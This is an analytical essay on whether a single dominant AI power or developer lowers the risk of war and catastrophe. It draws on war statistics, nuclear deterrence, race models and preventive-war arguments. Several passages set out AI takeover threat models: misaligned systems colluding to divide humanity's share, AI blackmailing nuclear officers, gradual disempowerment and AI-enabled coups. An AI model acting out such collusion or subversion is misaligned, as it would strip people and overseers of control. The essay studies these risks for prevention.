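*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) summarises results in which an even distribution of power went with less war in the nineteenth century, and a concentrated one went with less war in the twentieth. Even the twentieth-century result is weak evidence that a single dominant power makes war less likely, because measurements at five-year intervals provide only about twenty data points per century, and the two world wars account for much of the fighting.

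The index can also give the same score to worlds with one leader and with two. If two of five powers have 35 percent each and the other three have 10 percent each, the index is about 0.31. It is also about 0.31 if one power has 44.5 percent and the other four share the rest equally. So the twentieth-century result might support Waltz's argument for two superpowers rather than the case for a single dominant power. Nearly forty years after the original study, Lee Ray and Bentley (2010) still posed the connection as a question in the subtitle of *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*.

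Concentration of power may affect the size of wars more than their number, based on Wayman's data. The two strongest powers held less than half of all major-power capabilities about 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the major powers' wars with other states began in those years. Wars were therefore slightly less frequent when power was spread out, though the difference could be due to chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began when the top two held more than half were small. Wayman found a weaker relationship when he used different cutoffs. If the pattern is real, concentrated power made the worst wars less likely without making war rarer, which would matter a great deal to someone worried mainly about catastrophe.

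### Strong and weak pairs

Other studies compare pairs of states. A. F. K. Organski argued that a much stronger state "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that a much weaker one would be foolish to resist. Balance-of-power theorists reply that the stronger state will then want more. Powell's review finds support for both sides. Siverson and Tennefoss found that equality was safer, while Kim and Moul found that preponderance was. Neither Maoz nor Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found a significant relationship. Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) found that, from 1816 to 1965, war was less likely when one state in a pair was overwhelmingly stronger, but that other factors, such as whether the two were neighbours, mattered more.

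Powell offers a possible explanation for these conflicting results. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and either can go to war to try to take all of it. Let *q* be the share that one state already holds, *p* its chance of winning a war, and *c* the cost of fighting. If it cares only about its average return, it gains from war only when

$$p-c>q$$

Suppose two states each hold half of a territory and have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each, which is less than the 0.5 it already has, so neither attacks. If AI then raises one state's chance of winning to 90 percent, fighting is worth 0.8 to it, and it will want a new settlement. The weaker state would rather concede a great deal than fight. In the model, the two would always reach a deal if each knew how costly the other found war. When they are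 unsure, the stronger state may demand too much and the weaker one may refuse. But if the stronger state already held 90 percent of the territory, it would have nothing to gain by attacking.

War is therefore least likely when each state's share matches its power, whether or not the states are equally powerful. A state that suddenly gained dominance through AI would be far stronger than its existing share reflected, and that mismatch is the most dangerous condition in Powell's model. Peace could return once the other states had given up what the dominant state could take from them. If that peace counts as a benefit of dominance, then what those states gave up for it must be counted too, as part of *d* in the break-even rule.

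### The United States after 1989

Monteiro tests whether a unipolar world is peaceful by counting years and wars. He counts each year that one great power exists as a "great-power year". There were usually several great powers at once before 1946. He counts two from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States after that.

| | Several powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–89 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
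| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The United States was at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, fighting over Kuwait and Kosovo, then in Afghanistan and Iraq. That period covers less than a tenth of American history but accounts for more than a quarter of the country's years at war. On this evidence, a dominant power may fight much more often than an ordinary great power.

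The last row of the table, calculated from Monteiro's figures, makes unipolarity look better. Before 1946 the world had about six great powers at a time, so dividing by great-power years makes that era look more peaceful than it was. Counted by calendar year, a war involving a great power began about once every four years before 1946, once every fifteen during the Cold War, and once every five and a half under unipolarity. On this measure, the world as a whole did no worse with one dominant power than with several, and best with two.

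Both comparisons rest on only four American wars, and eleven of the thirteen years at war came in an unbroken run that began with the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. A different response to the attacks of 11 September could have made unipolarity look much more peaceful. Monteiro says the period is too short for a proper test, and he uses it mainly to illustrate his theory.

The absence of war between great powers under unipolarity is also not evidence that unipolarity prevents war, because there was only one great power. A fairer test would include what Monteiro calls major powers, which can deter an attack even though they cannot match the leader. His list includes India and Pakistan, which fought a war in Kargil in 1999, when American dominance was near its height. The United States fought no war with Russia or China, but it had not fought the Soviet Union during the Cold War either, so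 unipolarity may not be the reason. John Mueller argues that developed countries have stayed at peace since 1945 because people have turned against war, and that this did not require American primacy.

American wars since 1989 killed far fewer people than the world wars. Monteiro thinks it is hard to tell how much polarity had to do with this, partly because the United States chose to build armed forces that spend money to reduce casualties.

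### The latest figures from Uppsala

*UCDP* (2026), a release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. The eight included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel, but no direct war between great powers. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the highest number of such conflicts since 1992.

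Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed around 94,700, about 62 percent of all battle deaths. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed another 76,500, more than five times as many as the year before, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, fell to about 14,500.

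These figures are hard to use for or against unipolarity because people disagree about whether it has ended. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks, 2023) argues that the United States remained well ahead of China and that no other country was close. If so, the record number of conflicts broke out under a unipolar order, though it may look like a result of American decline. The theory also becomes impossible to test if someone calls the world unipolar when describing peaceful years and multipolar when describing violent ones.

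Deaths from organized violence also change much faster than the distribution of power. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reports almost 75,600 deaths in 2019. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, reports 310,000 in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023. America's lead over other countries changed only gradually during those years. Polarity may affect the long-run average, but particular wars explain most of the changes from year to year.

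### China and its neighbours

East Asia offers a longer-lasting example of a dominant power, though only a regional one. From the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 to the Opium War of 1839–42, China was by far the strongest state in the region. Korea and Vietnam generally accepted its senior rank, sent tribute and governed themselves, while Japan's ties with China were looser. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), David Kang counts only two wars among these four states in that period. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and spent two decades trying to hold it, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592 as a step towards conquering China. European states fought one another much more often over the same period.

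Kang attributes this peace only partly to Chinese power. He thinks shared Confucian ideas about rank also helped China's neighbours accept a junior position, and that China had little wish to rule them directly. A dominant AI power might share no such ideas with weaker states, and might want to rule them directly.

Kang counts only two wars partly because he excludes China's frequent fighting with the peoples on its northern and western frontiers, including the Qing dynasty's destruction of the Zunghar state in Central Asia in the 1750s. He also leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, before the Manchus ruled China, and a Qing expedition into Vietnam in 1788. China was fairly peaceful with neighbours that accepted its order but often fought those that did not. This resembles what Monteiro expects of a unipolar power, although he excludes empires such as China and Rome from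 his theory.

### One case, with nuclear rivals

The period since 1989 is the only modern example of a single power dominant across the world, so researchers cannot use statistics to separate the effects of unipolarity from those of the period's other features. The dominant country was a democracy with oceans between it and most of its rivals, and other countries were becoming more democratic. A dictatorship or a company with the same lead might behave quite differently.

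Most importantly, the rivals kept their nuclear weapons. None of the states that the United States fought in the four wars Monteiro counts had them. The United States may have stayed at peace with Russia and China because they could retaliate, in which case unipolarity explains little of that peace. Monteiro says in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that American preponderance could last "in our nuclear world" but would probably produce frequent conflict. He is describing a world in which the weaker nuclear powers can still protect themselves, but a dominant AI power would be stronger than the United States ever was.

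If AI did remove the deterrents, Waltz's argument for two powers would no longer apply, because it depends on both being able to retaliate. Wohlforth's argument would become stronger in one respect, since challenging the leader would be even more hopeless. But on Monteiro's account, Russia, China and North Korea would join the states that cannot deter the dominant power, and so become possible targets.

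How often a dominant power attacked other states might depend on how complete its dominance was. A power that could defeat every other state but not control their foreign policies might face many governments unwilling to submit. If it could control those policies, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and he says his theory would no longer apply. War between states might then stop because no government could start one, but no global data show how such a power would behave.

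*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds that war has historically been less frequent when attackers had greater advantages. This is some reason to doubt the common worry that war becomes more frequent when attacking is easier than defending. On that view, losing nuclear weapons as a deterrent would make war more likely, because they favour defenders. However, the finding comes from a world in which several states could attack, and it may not hold when only one can.

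Deaths might not fall even if there were fewer wars. About 37 percent of those killed in organised violence in 2025 died in one-sided violence or in fighting between non-state groups. A dominant power could prevent much of this killing if it wanted to. But if it massacred people itself, nobody could intervene, and the deaths would not count as deaths in wars between states.

### Would the deterrents survive?

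James Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter of a collection RAND edited with Perry World House that AI dominance would not end nuclear deterrence. His argument covers superintelligence, which he includes under "AGI." He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state safely conquer a nuclear rival.

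To escape retaliation, the AI leader would need either to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at once or to stop those that survived. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores, and hitting them all before the rival could respond. Thousands of steps would have to work together, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If a rival has 200 weapons that could each destroy a city, and an attack has an independent 99.9 percent chance of eliminating each one, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. The rival can make the attack harder with decoys and random movements. If AI made the oceans transparent, Fearon notes, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal and China could move its to Lake Qinghai.

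Cyberattacks might disable a rival's weapons without destroying them, but Fearon expects the effects to be temporary unless followed by a physical attack or the overthrow of the government. States can also disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks and use printed codes for communications that must go by radio.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be harder still. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles by smuggling bombs into the leader's cities or sending them to its ports in underwater drones. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

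Fearon thinks war is still possible between states with nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each bids by accepting more risk of escalation. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. New defences would also carry some danger, since a state trying to restore its ability to retaliate might start an arms race or adopt riskier ways of controlling its weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if no such strike would work.

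Fearon makes a strong case that no leader could be confident of disarming a major nuclear power soon after gaining an AI lead. His case is weaker if the lead lasts, or if it grows very quickly. Many of the countermeasures he describes take time to build, and a rival might not have that time if AI compressed decades of weapons research into months. He points out that the leader would also need time to turn its ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. Automated industry could shorten this delay for the leader more than for its rival.

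Fearon also admits that his argument fails if AI can control people's minds. A system that could persuade or blackmail the officers in charge of nuclear weapons would not have to find their submarines. He considers it "fanciful" that AI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. But subverting a few hundred officers is a much smaller task than persuading a country. He offers no considered view on the danger from AI systems with their own aims.

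If Fearon is right, the leading AI power might dominate most countries but could not safely invade those with nuclear weapons. It might fight wars with weak states, as the United States did after 1989, while the danger of nuclear war remained. He expects AI to add most to the danger from terrorists and other small groups with weapons of mass destruction, and thinks the United States and China may share an interest in preventing it.

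A bid for dominance would then reduce catastrophic risk by less than its supporters expect. In the earlier example, dominance lowers that risk from 20 to 12 percent. Three of those eight points might be expected to come from preventing nuclear war. If the deterrents survive and that danger is unchanged, the risk under the dominant power is 15 percent. Even if gaining dominance carried no risk, the largest loss from domination worth accepting would then fall from 9.1 to 5.9 percent of a free future's value.

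## Whether a single dominant AI developer makes loss of control less likely

If nuclear deterrence survives, a dominant power would have to reduce catastrophic risk mainly by keeping AI under control. The usual argument that dominance would help is that safety work takes time, which a developer with close rivals cannot spare. A developer without rivals could test one system for a year before building the next.

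Few people deny that competition makes developers less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. But this evidence concerns developers with rivals, so it bears only indirectly on a developer with none. Models of AI races give some idea of what would change as the number of rivals fell.

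### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has three other main variables:

- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*
- *s*, the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1

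Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

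Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has only made its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

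$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu}=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

(If this comes to more than 1, teams take every precaution.) With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose complete safety. Three teams choose *s* = 2/3, which leaves a one in three chance of disaster. The model's other formulas show what happens when teams know more:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
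|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners would benefit it. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a level of precaution *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader only 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

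More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Reducing enmity can also lower the risk more than reducing the number of teams. If five teams halve their enmity, the figures in the bottom row of the table fall to 20, 44 and 45 percent. These are lower in every column than if the five teams merged into three and stayed as hostile as before.

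In this model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution because it would gain nothing by skipping any. This follows directly from the assumptions that complete safety is always achievable and that its only drawback is slower development. A real developer without rivals might not know how to make its AI safe, however long it waited, or might underestimate the danger and neglect precautions.

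### When a leader holds back

Roussel and colleagues also assume that a developer can remove the danger, in their case by pausing. In the evenly matched, winner-takes-all contest described earlier, whether the two states paused or raced could depend on how much they trusted each other.

In the next case, one state has a lead and wins 88 percent of the time if both race or both pause. The model's formulas imply that the leader will pause, whatever its rival does, once it thinks losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The trailing state joins the pause only when that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the trailing state races and wins about 38 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

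In this model, a clear lead therefore makes restraint more likely, even with a rival present. Making defeat less bad also makes restraint more likely. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a win, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause at ratios as low as about 0.8, instead of 1.6.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a racer waits. In that model every player suffers the same catastrophic harm, which cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. A state might reason this way if it expected its rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway. For Roussel and colleagues the harm does not cancel out, because a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely.

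*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain restraint but not an all-out race, and in between they may do either. When both firms are showing restraint and one is clearly ahead, the leader chooses how far to go beyond what safety research has made safe, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. Its profits rise with its capability, so even a firm with a comfortable lead may accept some risk.

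Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that can build up a long lead in secret is more tempted to abandon restraint. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information increases risk, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see.

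### One lab or one rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of having fewer labs, using illustrative numbers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it considers only its own share of the extra danger.

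Gan assumes that three racing labs would get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. With two labs the chance falls to 53 percent, and with four or five it rises to 81 percent. If a common rule set the pace best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6 percent.

A lone lab would have no rivals to beat and would take into account all of the danger to its own business. By Gan's formula, it would therefore choose the same pace as the common rule and run the same 6 percent risk. On these numbers, a monopoly is far safer than a race, but three labs under an enforced speed limit are just as safe. Gan leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way, so even a lone lab might not wait nearly six years. If it accepted only 12 months of delay, the chance of catastrophe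 would be 47 percent.

The rule would have to limit how fast labs develop AI. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit that speed. Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in a three-way race would fall only to about 54 percent, partly because the labs would race faster.

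### Safety in numbers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft called *The Polarity Problem* that people are less likely to be disempowered if there are several superintelligences than if there is only one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single superintelligence would probably not share them, but among many, about a tenth would. People may also be able to form coalitions with some of the others, as small states do.

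If each of five systems has an independent 10 percent chance of being an ally, the chance of at least one ally is 41 percent. But developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake, in which case the chance could stay close to 10 percent.

Having more AI systems makes people safer if one aligned system can protect them from the rest, but less safe if one misaligned system can kill everyone. If each of five systems independently has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are aligned is only 59 percent. The argument for having several systems therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and it is strongest where alignment usually fails.

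Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgment tentative. They accept that people could die as bystanders in wars between superintelligences, and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer. They also concede that adding more AI projects may not make people safer overall, because more projects make it harder for humanity to avoid building dangerous systems, or to find and disable them.

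A world with several superintelligences might not last, either. In the draft's basic model, the first system permanently disables the second if

$$\text{attack time}<\text{lag}+\text{defence time}$$

If the second system is two months behind and an attack takes ten days to prepare, the first wins even if the second could defend itself within an hour. In the draft's example, someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days should see at least a 92 percent chance that only one system survives. Competition among developers a few months apart, as American and Chinese companies are now, could therefore end with a single superintelligence that nobody chose.

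*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post by a writer at the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, gives two more reasons to want several developers. The first is independent checking. A single organisation usually spends less looking for flaws than a whole industry would, and members of the public have often found problems that a company's own testers missed. The second is that a sole developer is a single point of failure. If its methods go wrong, nobody else has a comparable system for detecting the problem or resisting it. A thief also needs to break into only one place.

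A sole developer could imitate some of this by setting up competing internal teams and hiring outside testers, but its managers could ignore what the testers found. A rival company or a foreign government can act on its own findings. The post does not claim to prove that several developers are safer, and it admits that spreading powerful AI widely could let many people launch attacks that threaten civilisation. A reader points out in a comment that having several advanced systems makes it more likely both that at least one is well aligned and that at least one is badly aligned.

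### Collusion and gradual disempowerment

Several misaligned systems might also ally against people. Suppose two of them each control 45 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 10 percent. Either system could lose everything by fighting the other, but if they divide the human share, each gains another 5 percent of the total at little risk. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page lists a post that makes a "common-sense case" for expecting such alliances, and Cotra's scenario, in which American and Chinese military AIs turn on both governments, follows the same reasoning.

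Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that superintelligences will not avoid conflict by bargaining, because each can misrepresent its strength and the stronger one can break its word later. If so, collusion would be difficult, but people would find it just as difficult to form coalitions with AIs, and those coalitions are part of the case for preferring several superintelligences. AIs that could keep a bargain with people could probably keep one with each other. They might even keep bargains better than people do if they could read each other's code or jointly build another system to enforce the terms. Different designs and limits on communication would make collusion harder, and an aligned system could warn people about it, but having several systems offers little protection if all of them are misaligned.

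People could also lose control while every AI system follows its instructions, through a process known as gradual disempowerment. If competing companies required staff to approve each of their AI systems' decisions, and this delayed every decision by a day, one company could drop the approvals and take customers from the others, who would then drop theirs too. Governments and armies face similar pressure when their rivals decide faster. Eventually nobody would understand the work well enough to give the systems different instructions, and any institution that put people back in charge would fall behind. This is not loss of control in the strict sense, because no misaligned system has escaped, but if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects it would still be a catastrophe and would belong in *m*.

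Gradual disempowerment is a good argument for dominance, because a developer without competitors could keep requiring human approval without losing business. But competitors could also agree to keep requiring it, provided each could check that the others did. And even a careful dominant developer would keep only its own people in charge. Everyone else would have lost their say when it became dominant, all at once instead of gradually.

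### Having a lead and trying to get one

Most of the evidence concerns developers that are still racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing involves being willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and a developer seeking dominance is still racing until it succeeds. The argument that a developer with a secure lead makes loss of control less likely rests on models, which mostly assume that the developer knows how to be safe. No AI company has yet had a lead large enough to test these models.

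The timing of a secure lead also matters. Gan assumes that in an 18-month race, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months. A developer that became secure only by finishing first would already have run nearly all of that risk. To reduce the risk, it would have to be safe from its rivals before those last months and then slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead provides time for safety is true only if the leader is willing to let its lead shrink.

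A project with no rivals in its own country can also still be racing against foreign ones. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the United States government took over the development of artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but expects that such a project would probably aim to build AGI before America's adversaries do. The paper recommends risk thresholds at which work must stop, protected ways for staff to dissent, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.

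Such a project would need these rules because having no domestic rivals would not make it careful. The board's power would depend on whether Congress and the courts could enforce its decisions. A developer that had become the dominant AI power could ignore the board, Congress and the courts, so its precautions would last only as long as its leaders wanted. If outsiders could still enforce the precautions, the developer would be safer but not fully dominant.

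## How seeking and holding dominance can cause catastrophe

If seeking and holding dominance made catastrophe more likely, accepting domination would mean giving up freedom without gaining safety. The added danger could come during the attempt, while rivals can still stop it, or later, when nobody can stop whoever controls the dominant power.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* takes its premises from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and tries to show that the same premises make racing self-defeating. (The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.) Katzke and Futerman's argument goes like this:

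1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over the rest.
2. States know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. Each state will therefore see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and has reason to attack before the rival finishes.
4. An AI system that could defeat any great power could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would be fatal.
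5. The few people in control of such a system would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and army as over foreign states.
6. A state that races must therefore avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own constitution, and it gains little by racing if it fails at any of these.

The first premise holds only if superintelligence arrives as a sudden leap and can defeat nuclear deterrence. If it arrived slowly, other states would have time to build their own, or to see the danger and interfere, possibly by attacking. But a sudden leap makes superintelligence harder to control, because its developers have little time to learn how, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger one built soon afterwards.

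Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would lose the usual reason to race. It might try to keep its progress secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide because it uses a great deal of electricity and employs well-known researchers. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time for safety. Rivals will also keep up if they can steal the leader's work. If they can't, force may be their only way to stop the leader, and a project confined to a few secure sites is easier to destroy.

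The argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who doubts this can reject all the argument's conclusions, but also loses the main reason to seek dominance. The argument does not show that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits. If superintelligence has only a one in four chance of being decisive, the benefits of winning and the dangers peculiar to a decisive weapon both shrink by about three quarters, and which is larger remains an open question. But the argument does rule out claiming the benefits while treating the dangers as far-fetched.

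A government trying to prevent a rival's dominance might protect itself while endangering everyone else. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. But if China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, American restraint would leave the world with a 2 percent chance of loss of control, compared with at least 10 percent if the United States builds.

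Whether restraint can last depends on how states rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman think both states would prefer that neither raced. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But a government that expects to use dominance well may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and in that case better inspections would not persuade it to stop racing.

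### Why a rival might strike first

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens, and some German generals in 1914 wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming. A declining state might accept a peaceful settlement if it could rely on the rising state to honour it. But the rising state will soon be strong enough to break its word, so war can break out even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

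*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Even sincere leaders might leave office or change their minds, and how they behave while they have rivals is weak evidence of how they would behave without any.

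Even if rivals believed the leader's promise of good behaviour, they might still have a reason to stop its project. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state may fear being subjugated, but may also fear that superintelligence, once released, will threaten humanity. The leader's good intentions would not remove the second fear.

A simple calculation gives some idea of when an attack would look worthwhile. Let *x* be the chance, as the rival sees it, that the leader will subjugate it if it does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *n* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If the rival thinks subjugation and nuclear war are equally bad, it gains by attacking when

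$$n<\frac{xs}{1-x+xs}$$

Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of working. If the rival is 90 percent sure of each of these claims, it puts the chance that all three are true at about 73 percent and would accept up to a 62 percent chance of nuclear war. If it gives each claim a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 12.5 percent and the limit falls to about 8 percent. Analysts who disagree about preventive war may therefore disagree mainly about what rival governments will believe.

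Leaders have accepted large risks before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. He was trying to remove missiles that threatened American cities but would not have allowed the Soviet Union to rule the United States.

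Still, there are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. Cyberattacks, meanwhile, may not stop an AI project.

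The history of nuclear weapons supports those who doubt that states would attack a rival to stop it becoming dominant. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, after China had the bomb. Neither attacked. However, nobody expected Chinese bombs to leave the superpowers defenceless, so their restraint is weaker evidence that states would hold back against a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

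Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If doubt that AI can improve so rapidly is what prevents an attack, the risk may rise sharply near the end of a race. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides their argument into three claims: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would therefore sabotage the project, and the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. If all three are true, the bid fails without a war. The danger is greatest if China is ready to attack and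 the United States refuses to back down. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would deliberately keep countries able to destroy one another's computing power, so that none could safely make such a bid.

The leader could also start a war. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one. A leader that bombed foreign data centres would be defending a position it already held, so this danger is part of *u*, the risk once a dominant power is in place. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. However, it could not have been sure of winning quickly, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be.

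Rivals' fears can lead them to start a preventive war even if those fears are mistaken. Fearon may be right that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, but a rival that disagreed might still attack. A bid for dominance could therefore cause a war even if it could never have succeeded.

Fear could also lead to accidents. A state that expected a disarming strike might let machines launch its missiles so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and suggest that automated launch might appeal most to states that are falling behind their rivals. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its command systems.

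In the earlier example, where dominance cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent, making a bid for it is worse than not bidding if the transition risk exceeds 9.1 percent, even if domination itself does no harm. A 3 percent chance of preventive war and an independent 7 percent chance of losing control during the attempt would exceed that threshold, with a combined risk of 9.8 percent.

### Coups inside the dominant power

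A state that won dominance without a war could still fall under the control of a few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

If AI systems loyal only to a leader could do the work of the army and the civil service, the leader would not need people who might refuse to take part in a coup, and could even replace those who had helped. Armies might be cautious about such systems, but competition with other armies could push them to adopt robots before building adequate safeguards.

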